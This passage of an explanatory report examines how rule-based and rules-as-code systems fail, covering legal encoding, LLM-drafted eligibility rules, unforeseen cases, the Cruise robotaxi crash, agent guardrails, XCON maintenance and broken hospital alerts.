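Where the Act was vague, participants often marked the term with an asterisk and noted that a person had to interpret it. This resembles abstention, and it avoids the false precision of the poverty line in the bankruptcy experiment. Witt and colleagues point out that even a careful encoding is still one reading of the law, because only the courts can settle what an Australian statute means. Australian courts do not answer hypothetical questions, so an agency cannot ask them to approve its code in advance.

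A second encoding can expose mistakes in the first. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes how, when researchers encoded family benefits in Catala, a programming language designed for law, they found a rule that an earlier encoding had omitted. For housing benefits, they found many small choices of interpretation by analysing the law and interviewing people rather than by comparing outputs.

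### Missing requirements in spacecraft software

Poor communication between specialists and programmers has long caused dangerous errors. In 1993, Lutz studied software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft that could have had serious or catastrophic effects. According to a summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), there were 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Testers found all of them before the software went into use, but only late in development, during integration and system testing.

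About half of the errors were in functions that existed but did not meet the requirements. In other cases, programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Wrong values in conditions and limits, like the wrong boundary in the insurance example, were especially dangerous, and 73 per cent of those that testers found were related to safety.

Lutz traced each error to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake more likely. Programmers most often misunderstood the requirements, and in nearly half of those safety-related cases a requirement was missing. Errors unrelated to safety came more often from the design stage. When two components didn't fit together, the usual cause was poor communication between teams, not within them. Lutz therefore recommended more informal contact between teams, looking for hazards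 early, and writing requirements for invalid data and unexpected conditions.

The study covers two projects from one organisation, and their control software is very different from a benefits calculator. But later evidence also points to omissions. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 and attributed 40 per cent to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations.

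### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can now draft rules from a policy document. The finished rules run deterministically, so a mistake the model makes once while writing them affects every later case until someone corrects it.

Suppose a provision affects 5,000 claims, and a model misreads it at random 2 per cent of the time. If the model decides each claim separately, it will get about 100 wrong. If it instead writes one rule that a program applies to every claim, there is a 98 per cent chance that no claims are wrong and a 2 per cent chance that all 5,000 are. The expected number of errors is 100 either way. But a reviewer only has to check one rule instead of 5,000 decisions, so writing the rule once is much safer if the reviewer is competent, though much riskier if nobody reviews the rule.

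*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict which company founders would succeed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, read 120 founders' profiles and wrote 30 rules at a time as short programs, which ran on all 4,500 founders without further use of the model. The researchers kept a rule only if it matched between 1 and 50 per cent of founders and those founders had succeeded significantly more often than average. Typically 60 to 70 per cent of the rules passed. Lawmakers have no equally simple filter, because past outcomes can show whether a rule predicts success but not whether it states the law correctly. The founder rules can also carry learned bias, since the model wrote them after seeing who had succeeded. One favours founders who attended a top-50 university and have already sold a company or taken one public.

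#### Georgetown's experiments

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman, Digital Government Hub) reports four experiments at Georgetown University on whether language models can turn SNAP and Medicaid policy into code. The team ran them between June 2024 and February 2025, using policies from seven states.

In the first experiment, three models did better on eligibility questions when asked about one condition at a time than when asked to list all the conditions. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized the official policy documents. Its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete, and an incomplete summary can leave out an exception.

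The third experiment asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of rules with each state's values. Without the policy documents, it got every citizenship and work requirement right and every income and asset limit wrong. The requirements tend to be the same in every state, while the limits vary. Giving the model the documents largely solved this problem. Without a template, however, small differences in the wording of the request changed the results.

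In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote complete eligibility programs from policy excerpts:

| Instructions | Decisions | Does the program run? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple request | Incorrect | Yes, but unstable |
| Detailed instructions that addressed the first program's faults | Partly correct | Yes |
| Separate steps: summary, outline, then code | Incorrect | No |

Splitting the work into separate steps did not help, because mistakes in one step carried over into the next, much as they do between policy staff and programmers. Kennan and colleagues concluded that models can support the work, but complex policies still require outside knowledge and human oversight. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

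#### Results from 2026

Newer results are better, though on smaller tasks. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five runs. All five ended with a rule that passed six test cases the model had not seen. Three were right at the first attempt, and the other two needed one repair of a syntax mistake. The model repaired faulty drafts at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the error message only named the missing symbol, and in 10 of 10 when the message explained the fix.

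Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A benefits manual also contains far more than one sentence, and a model that encodes each provision correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently, has only a 45 per cent chance of getting 40 provisions all right. Asking another model to review the result may not be enough. In the same work, models reviewed sets of 64 rules and prompts containing a rule that could never fire. They found it in only two or three cases out of ten, while a simple automatic check found it every time.

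A rule that runs but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous than a syntax mistake, which stops the program from running and so gets noticed. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to look for such errors in rules about who may use which data. The program translates each generated rule back into English, and a language model judges whether the original policy sentence states that rule. If it finds a mismatch, a person reviews the rule beside the sentence. In the insurance example, this might catch "less than $1,500", because the English version would differ from the law. It is less likely to help if the model misunderstands a sentence in the same way when generating the rule and when judging it.

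Researchers also need a sound standard for judging generated rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that a model's rules closely matched those written by people, but warned that models can produce plausible but wrong rules. Agreement with people is only modest reassurance, given how the bankruptcy teams performed. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* observes that earlier studies mostly compared encoded rules with an agency's own code, a calculator or one another, any of which may contain the same mistake. It instead compares rules with outside records, including company disclosures and insurers' decisions.

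Mistakes may be especially hard to notice when generated rules are used to judge something else. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to encode the rules of California's SNAP scheme. They then used a solver to test, on 50 appeal cases, whether the reasons in official benefit notices were consistent with those rules. The solver found notices that seemed reasonable to human readers but did not meet the legal requirements. Such a tool could help people challenge a refusal. But if the model left out an exception, the solver would wrongly reject every notice that correctly relied on it.

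## Cases the authors did not foresee

A program can implement a sound law exactly and still harm someone whose situation the lawmakers never considered. Rules describe cases in general terms, and new cases keep arising that those terms do not clearly include or exclude.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't settle those cases, so somebody has to decide them.

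More careful drafting only reduces the problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives two reasons: lawmakers don't know every combination of facts the future will bring, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't imagined. People who ban cars from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Hart accepts that complete rules would be possible if the world had a finite number of features and lawmakers knew them all. Even then, they would have many cases to consider, since 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways.

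A program needs an exact test, so its author must settle the debatable cases in advance. Suppose an automatic gate at a park turns away anything with wheels and a motor. It keeps out a motorised toy car and a motorised wheelchair but lets in a horse and carriage. Hart criticised lawyers who fix the meaning of a word this way, because they decide future cases without knowing what those cases will involve.

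Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagines local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is certainly a vehicle, but whether the rule should keep it out depends on what the rule is for. He also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A program that tests for sleep would fine the passenger and release the other man.

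According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller argued that the words of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by themselves. His disagreement with Hart matters to anyone who writes rules for a computer. If Hart is right, an author can list the doubtful terms and have the program pass cases involving them to a person. That precaution would not catch Fuller's truck, because nobody doubts that a truck is a vehicle.

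The partial answer in Hart's chapter is that some subjects suit fixed rules better than others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances change people's view of a killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to describe. But what counts as reasonable care varies so much that the law states only a general standard and leaves courts to apply it. By the same reasoning, a fixed rule is better suited to limiting a drug dose than to judging whether a patient is well enough to go home.

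### The qualification problem

AI researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to list the conditions for an action to succeed. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem and described it in *Circumscription* (1980). A person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Anyone can add further conditions, and a rule that listed them all would be almost impossible to use.

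John McCarthy illustrates the qualification problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A man who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the questioner rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it, and he could keep raising such possibilities after any finite list of them had been ruled out.

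McCarthy's remedy was to have the program assume that the boat will work unless something prevents it, and that the only things that could prevent it are those the program can derive from its facts. He called this assumption circumscription and gave it an exact logical form. If the program is given the facts that A, B and C are blocks, it concludes by circumscription that nothing else is a block. If it is then told that D is a block too, it has to withdraw that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

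Some people suggested using probabilities instead, on the grounds that a bridge is merely unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of bridges or sea monsters at all, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. But he wrote that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". Its conclusion is right only if the program has all the relevant facts.

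### Counting what is not recorded as false

Many working systems make a cruder version of this assumption, usually called the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program can't derive as false. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains it with an electrical system. The user lists the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken, and the program concludes that every other switch is down and every other breaker works. In logical terms, suppose a program has the rules "if b₁ then a" and "if b₂ then a", and no other rule that leads to a. Under the assumption, they become

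a if and only if (b₁ or b₂).

The original rules never allow the conclusion that a is false, but the new statement allows it as soon as the program fails to establish b₁ and b₂.

The assumption saves much typing and lets an author write a general rule first and add exceptions later. In another of the chapter's examples, a program assumes that guests at a beach resort can swim there. If the resort is on an enclosed bay near a big city, the program assumes they can't, but if that bay is in British Columbia, it assumes they can. Each added fact reverses the previous conclusion, so a program that lacks the last fact gives the wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing.

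How dangerous this is depends on how complete the records are. Suppose a hospital's program permits penicillin whenever the patient's record shows no allergy to it. In two hospitals, 100 of every 1,000 patients are allergic. Staff at the first have asked 950 of the 1,000 about allergies, and staff at the second have asked 600. If the patients they missed are typical and everyone answers correctly, the results are as follows:

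| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy recorded | 95 | 60 |
| Asked, and not allergic | 855 | 540 |
| Never asked | 50 | 400 |
| Allergic patients for whom the program permits penicillin | 5 | 40 |

The same rule endangers eight times as many people in the second hospital. The program can't distinguish a patient who has no allergy from one nobody has asked, because the field is empty for both. A third value, "unknown", would separate the two cases, and the author would then have to decide how the program should handle it.

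### MYCIN and cholera

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes a gap in MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised on infections. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and without treatment for that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

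MYCIN's rules about bacteria and drugs could all have been correct. McCarthy points out that the program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but had no concept of illness or death. It therefore could not compare the length of a treatment with the time the patient had left. Adding a rule about cholera would have fixed this case, but not others where the immediate danger was something other than the bacteria.

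McCarthy thought that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN worked reasonably well for users who had common sense and understood its limits. The experts he asked disagreed about whether it was fit for sale. Some would have accepted it if someone kept it up to date with new tests, diagnoses and drugs, while others thought it far from usable because it could not recognise its own limitations.

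AI researchers called such programs brittle. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) lists the two major limitations of large software as brittleness on problems its builders hadn't foreseen and the amount of labour needed to build it. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) compares an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People's performance declines more gradually outside their own field because they can fall back on general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can check for loose connections, switch it off and on, or remember what was wrong with the car last month. A program for diagnosing skin diseases lacks this general knowledge, so it might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

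Lenat and Feigenbaum also give a reason why authors tend to stop before covering the rare cases. They estimate that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for a program to perform many useful tasks competently, and that about as many again would take it much of the way to covering everything an expert knows. But each of these additional rules is seldom needed, so it adds little to average performance. An organisation that judges a program by its average performance will see little reason to pay for the additional rules.

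Waiting for rare cases to arrive and then adding rules is slow. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and there are 1,000 kinds of unusual claim, each of which makes up one claim in 100,000. The agency writes a correct new rule every time it meets a new kind. The chance that a particular kind doesn't appear in the first year is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 per cent.

So after a year of constant repairs, the agency would still not have come across about 370 of the kinds of claim it failed to foresee, and after five years about seven would remain. In practice the numbers would be higher, because new kinds of work and family keep appearing and some older rules go out of date.

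### What happens when no rule fits

When a deterministic program accepts a case its authors did not foresee, it takes a default action, applies a rule that fits the case poorly, or abstains.

The five gentamicin rules do not cover patients on dialysis, for whom all three outcomes are possible. If no creatinine clearance is on record, the program in effect defaults to the full dose. If there is one, the reduced-dose rule fires but does not account for the drug that dialysis removes. A program that required confirmation that the patient was not on dialysis would abstain.

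A default action for cases the rules don't cover is safest when one option is clearly less dangerous than the others, as stopping is for a train. A program that prescribes drugs has no such option. Refusing a benefit claim by default can leave the claimant unable to pay rent, even though it may look cautious to an official.

A misapplied rule is harder to notice than a default because the output looks like any other decision and the program can cite a rule to justify it, as with MYCIN's advice on cholera. When someone entered a bacterium not on its list, however, MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" and went no further. McCarthy calls this stubborn, but it was safer than the cholera advice because the doctor knew that the program had no answer.

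Abstention also requires a rule, and an author who has never thought of dialysis won't write "if the patient is on dialysis, abstain". Authors can partly solve this by listing the cases the program may decide and excluding all others. For example, a dosing program might accept only adults on general wards with complete records and no other treatment in progress. The last condition excludes dialysis patients even if the author never thought of dialysis, but it also excludes many patients the program could have handled well.

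#### Five reasons to abstain

The framework for antibiotic advice by Gárate and colleagues takes this approach. One set of rules works out which class of antibiotic might suit the patient, and a separate set decides whether the program may recommend it. Abstention counts as a correct result, and the program must record which of five reasons applies:

1. Missing inputs: the record lacks information that the program needs.
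2. Unknown or unquantified risk: the patient has a risk factor that the rules can't assess.
3. Conflicting signals: the facts trigger rules that contradict each other.
4. Explicit exclusion: the case belongs to a group that the authors have ruled out.
5. Conservative ambiguity: nothing forbids a recommendation, but enough uncertainty remains that the designers prefer not to give one.

The framework also forbids silent defaults, so the system could not treat an empty allergy field as a "no" if the authors had made the field mandatory. The categories should help with maintenance as well. If most abstentions come from missing inputs, the hospital needs better records, whereas many conflicts would suggest a problem with the rules. But categories 2 and 4 work only if an author has described the risk factor or the excluded group in advance. The system can still miss a danger that nobody has thought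 of if it leaves no gap or conflict in the record.

Gárate and colleagues propose testing such a program on a fixed set of invented cases, each of which isolates one mechanism and has an expected answer. The main measure is the share of cases in which the program gives that answer. This shows whether the program follows its rules, not whether patients recover, and the researchers call it necessary but not sufficient for clinical use. The test also cannot reveal unforeseen cases, because it includes only cases that someone thought to write.

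#### The cost of abstaining often

A program that always abstained would never give bad advice, but it would be useless. Gárate and colleagues accept that their design covers fewer cases so that it can be more cautious. They report coverage only descriptively and set no target for it.

The cost shows up in the second hospital in the penicillin example. If the program abstains for everyone with an unknown allergy status, it protects the 40 allergic patients but hands over 400 cases, nine-tenths of which it would have got right. In general, if p is the chance that the program's answer would be wrong, H the harm that a wrong answer does and C the cost of handing the case over, abstention is worthwhile when

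p × H > C.

Here p is 0.1, so the program should abstain if a wrong answer is more than ten times as bad as a handover. That is surely true of giving penicillin to an allergic patient, but it may not be true of a minor benefit decision that the agency can easily reverse.

C is not fixed, however. At five minutes each, 400 cases take more than 33 hours of staff time. If nobody has that time, the cases form a queue, and for a patient with a severe infection the wait may be more dangerous than a small chance of an unsuitable drug. Staff may also start to approve cases without looking at them. The first hospital has the same policy and the same p, but hands over only 50 cases because its records are better. Asking more patients about allergies would therefore help the second hospital more than any change to the rules. Nobody can estimate p for a truly unforeseen case, so the formula helps only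 with gaps in knowledge that the authors already know about.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers have a separate standard for dangers of this sort. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers vehicles that are dangerous even though every part works as its designers intended. For example, an emergency braking system may fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, although its camera and code are working correctly.

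The standard traces such hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, so the vehicle does the wrong thing in a situation its designers left out, or a component may perform too poorly, as when a camera can't see through fog. Either insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, such as the fog, exposes it.

Engineers then sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, for instance by keeping it off the road in fog. They have to search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and many hours of driving, but they can't establish that none are left. The standard therefore calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and for companies to keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are in use.

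#### The Cruise collision

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a good example. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause.

The taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

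The car then classified the frontal impact as a side collision and drove towards the kerb instead of staying where it was. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Fortune (2024) describes her injuries as severe.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another crash. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published a recall notice that explains how Cruise's software decided whether to pull over, as it did in many cases, or remain stationary. A collision detection subsystem considered features of the impact, such as which other road users it involved and whether it was frontal or from the side. The software followed its designers' policy for a side collision, so the failure was that the rule applied to a case it did not fit.

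The software also lost track of the woman. Most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, which detects objects with laser light. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The taxi had also misjudged its position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. In effect, the software made a closed-world assumption, because it drove as if nobody was there once it lost track of her, even though it had tracked a pedestrian directly ahead of the car a moment earlier. A rule to stay still whenever a nearby pedestrian disappears from view after an impact might have prevented the dragging, whatever type of collision the software had recorded.

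The car combined learned and designed parts. Cruise, like its competitors, used trained neural networks to detect and classify objects, so the failure to recognise the woman's legs was probably a failure of a learned component. People had designed the policy of pulling over after certain collisions. It is less clear whether a trained model or hand-written code labelled the impact as a side collision. The policy was reasonable, but the car applied it to a collision it had misclassified, and the policy's designers had not provided for a person under the car. The crash is therefore not simply evidence against rules or against learning.

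Under ISO 21448, the recognition failure was insufficient performance, the missing provision was an incomplete specification, and a person lying mostly out of view was the triggering condition. American recall law doesn't depend on these distinctions. NHTSA lists the problem as a software defect and quotes Cruise's explanation that it could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path. The recall covered 950 vehicles because all of them had the same subsystem.

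### Rules and learning on unusual roads

Simulations can test driving decisions separately from perception. nuPlan, a benchmark that the self-driving company Motional introduced in 2021, recreates recorded traffic and gives the planning software the positions of nearby vehicles and people. The software chooses a path and receives a score from 0 to 100 based on factors including collisions, progress and comfort.

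Hand-written rules did very well in ordinary traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three lane positions to produce 15 possible paths, simulates each one and follows the one with the best score. PDM-Closed scored 92 when the other vehicles reacted to it, while the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 72. A version with an added learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

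But all 15 paths stay close to the middle of the lane, so the planner has no good option if something blocks the lane. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced interPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan's scenes. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could handle these safely. The best results came from having a language model choose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carry it out.

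A second set of difficult scenes, Test14-hard, allows a closer comparison with later work. The learned planner's scores come from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025). In the "recorded" columns, other vehicles repeat what they did in the original recording, whatever the planner does.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, recorded | Ordinary scenes, reacting | Hard scenes, recorded | Hard scenes, reacting |
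|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner, with rules to refine its paths | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

The rule-based planner lost more points than the learned one when the scenes got harder, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's plateau would suggest. It was still ahead on the hard scenes when other vehicles reacted. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to it, because the hard scenes were chosen for its poor results, and any planner would look brittle on scenes chosen that way. For *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it did worst.

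The combined planner came first in every column, plausibly because a trained model can suggest paths that no author thought of, while the rules can reject those that would lead to a crash. The combination can still fail in cases nobody foresaw, because a planner that scores 82 in hard scenes still makes mistakes in some of them, and a learned planner is limited by the situations in its training data.

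### Rules that limit language-model agents

Developers also use written rules to restrict what agents built on language models may do. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider. The rules are explicit, but their effect is not always deterministic, since this last response depends on a language model.

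Hand-written rules intercepted over 90 per cent of unsafe programs written by a coding agent, stopped every hazardous action by a simulated household robot, and kept a simulated car within traffic law in all eight test scenarios. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. However, the researchers wrote the coding rules from the descriptions of the risks in the test set, one rule for each of 25 categories. The results show how well rules can cover dangers that their authors know about, but provide no evidence of how well they cover any others.

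A second experiment comes closer to testing unforeseen cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, write the rules. For the coding agent and the robot, o1 saw a tenth of the risky scenarios, and they tested its rules on the rest. For the car, o1 saw the laws but no example scenarios.

| Agent | New scenarios | Hazards caught | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 675 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
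| Household robot | 225 | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| Car | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The robot's figures are uncertain because the paper describes 95.56 per cent both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as the rules' precision, which is the share of interventions that were justified. It gives the recall, the share of hazards caught, as 70.96 per cent. The table follows the first description, which fits the size of the test set, since 215 out of 225 is 95.56 per cent. In that case, 70.96 per cent would fit 215 justified interventions out of 303, with 88 safe actions blocked. If the paper's precision and recall labels are right instead, the rules missed 29 per cent of the robot's hazards.

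Rules can miss cases that are similar to the ones they cover. Some coding rules protected only the files and folders that had appeared in the examples and overlooked similar ones. A rule against heating unsuitable objects on a stove did not cover a kettle full of wine. One traffic rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain, but only when the car was in the fast lane.

Other generated rules were too broad. To prevent dangerous spills, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The hand-written rule listed what the robot could safely pour water into and stopped it from pouring onto anything else. That rule would protect a new kind of electrical device without any change, but the robot could not water a new kind of houseplant until someone added it to the list.

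These new scenarios still came from the same collections as the examples, and those for the coding agent and the robot belonged to the same broad categories of risk. Rules would probably catch a smaller share of hazards in a category their author had never seen. Current language models may write better rules than o1 did, but they too have to work from dangers that somebody has described or that they can anticipate.

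## Interactions among rules and changes over time

Rules that are each right for the cases their authors had in mind can still do harm together. Suppose a benefits agency uses these three:

1. Returned-letter rule: if a letter to a claimant comes back undelivered, then mark the claimant's address as unconfirmed.
2. Suspension rule: whenever the program marks an address as unconfirmed, suspend payments and post a letter asking the claimant to confirm it.
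3. Closure rule: if a claim has gone 60 days without a payment, then close it.

In a benefits agency's program, a returned-letter rule keeps the records accurate, a suspension rule stops payments to people who have left the area, and a closure rule clears away abandoned claims. If a claimant moves house and forgets to tell the agency, the next letter comes back, so the program suspends her payments and posts a request for confirmation to her old address. Sixty days later it closes her claim, although she was entitled to the money throughout and never received a warning. Removing any one of the rules would have kept the claim open, so it is hard to say which rule is faulty.

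The order of events also matters. Suppose the claimant phones with her new address, and the agency treats it as confirmed and resumes any suspended payments. If the letter comes back on Monday and she phones on Wednesday, the program suspends her payments for two days. But if she phones before the letter comes back, the program marks her new, correct address as unconfirmed and suspends her payments until she confirms it again.

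### Why readable rules don't make a readable system

The closure rule doesn't mention addresses, so to foresee what happened to the claimant, a reader would have to know every other rule that can stop a payment and every rule that can trigger one of those. Five rules form 10 pairs, but 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs and 40 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can identify the harmful ones by reading the rules one at a time.

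Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, also point out that a rule usually doesn't state what job it does in the system. In their example, a program that displays a car's condition has one rule that warns of a low tyre and another that warns of low brake fluid. A driver with both problems needs both warnings, but a rule engine that picks one matching rule and stops would display only one. A reader can't tell from either rule which behaviour the rule's author wanted. Yen and colleagues' remedy was to have rule authors name each task separately and state how the engine should choose rules for it, for example by using every rule that applies or only the most specific.

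Software can do some of this checking, but not all of it. Without the closure rule, the other two rules in the benefits example could trigger each other forever, because each request for confirmation would come back and prompt another. A person can see this loop, but no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

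The mathematician Henry Rice later extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever give a particular answer, whether two programs always give the same answers, or whether a given rule will ever fire.

These results concern general programs, which can keep adding to their stored data without limit. They do not rule out an answer for a particular program, and many rule sets are much simpler. If a program's decisions depend on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts and each rule can fire only once, the program always stops. A computer could in principle try every combination of those facts, but a long list has far too many combinations to try.

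### XCON

XCON, a program at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, has the best-known history of any large rule base. A VAX-11 computer typically had about 90 components, and customers' orders often left some out. XCON, originally called R1, checked each order, added what was missing and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. McDermott (1980) wrote in *R1* that the program had enough knowledge to recognise what to do at each step.

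Written rules worked better for the company than its three earlier attempts to automate the task. Those attempts failed partly because conventional code made it hard to see how the pieces affected one another and to add new knowledge, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*. The first version of the rule-based program, tested in 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and managers who had expected an instant expert almost cancelled it three times. After more than 50 person-years of work, it had about 3,500 rules.

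Bobrow and colleagues' breakdown of the added rules shows why the program grew so much:

| Purpose of the new rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements to existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor improvements to the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

Half of the growth therefore came from changes in what the company sold and what it wanted the program to do, so the company would have had to add those rules even if the first version had been perfect.

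*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changes every working day. If 99 per cent of the changes had been right, the other 1 per cent would still have introduced 31 new faults a year. Soloway and colleagues considered the program's performance satisfactory but reported that it was becoming harder to change. Yen and colleagues call the maintenance problem a "nightmare". The company designed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it.

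XCON configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues judged its upkeep expensive but well worth the cost. People also tended to notice its mistakes, because a computer with a missing part can't be assembled properly and the customer has to wait, whereas failures in hospital alerts can be much harder to notice.

### Four broken alerts in Boston

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures of rule-based alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They fitted a trend to the number of alerts on days when each alert worked, allowing for gradual growth and fewer alerts on weekends. They then compared this trend with the number of alerts during the failure to estimate how many were missing or extra.

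| Alert | Cause | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years |
| Test two-year-olds for lead | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All alerts | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Prescribe aspirin or a similar drug to heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

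Fewer patients than alerts were involved, because the same alert can fire several times for one patient.

The amiodarone failure was hard to notice at first. Amiodarone can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted a yearly test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. When the drug's code changed in November 2009, existing patients' records kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients got the new code, which wasn't in the rule, but none of them was due for an alert for another year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert to outside colleagues, and it didn't fire. The hospital corrected it the next day.

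The lead alert stopped because the two added conditions had no values to match. The rule checked a child's smoking status without specifying which answer would count, and the program treated such a condition as false for everyone. Wright and colleagues think someone may have meant to edit a different rule. The hand-kept log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to see the earlier version of the rule.

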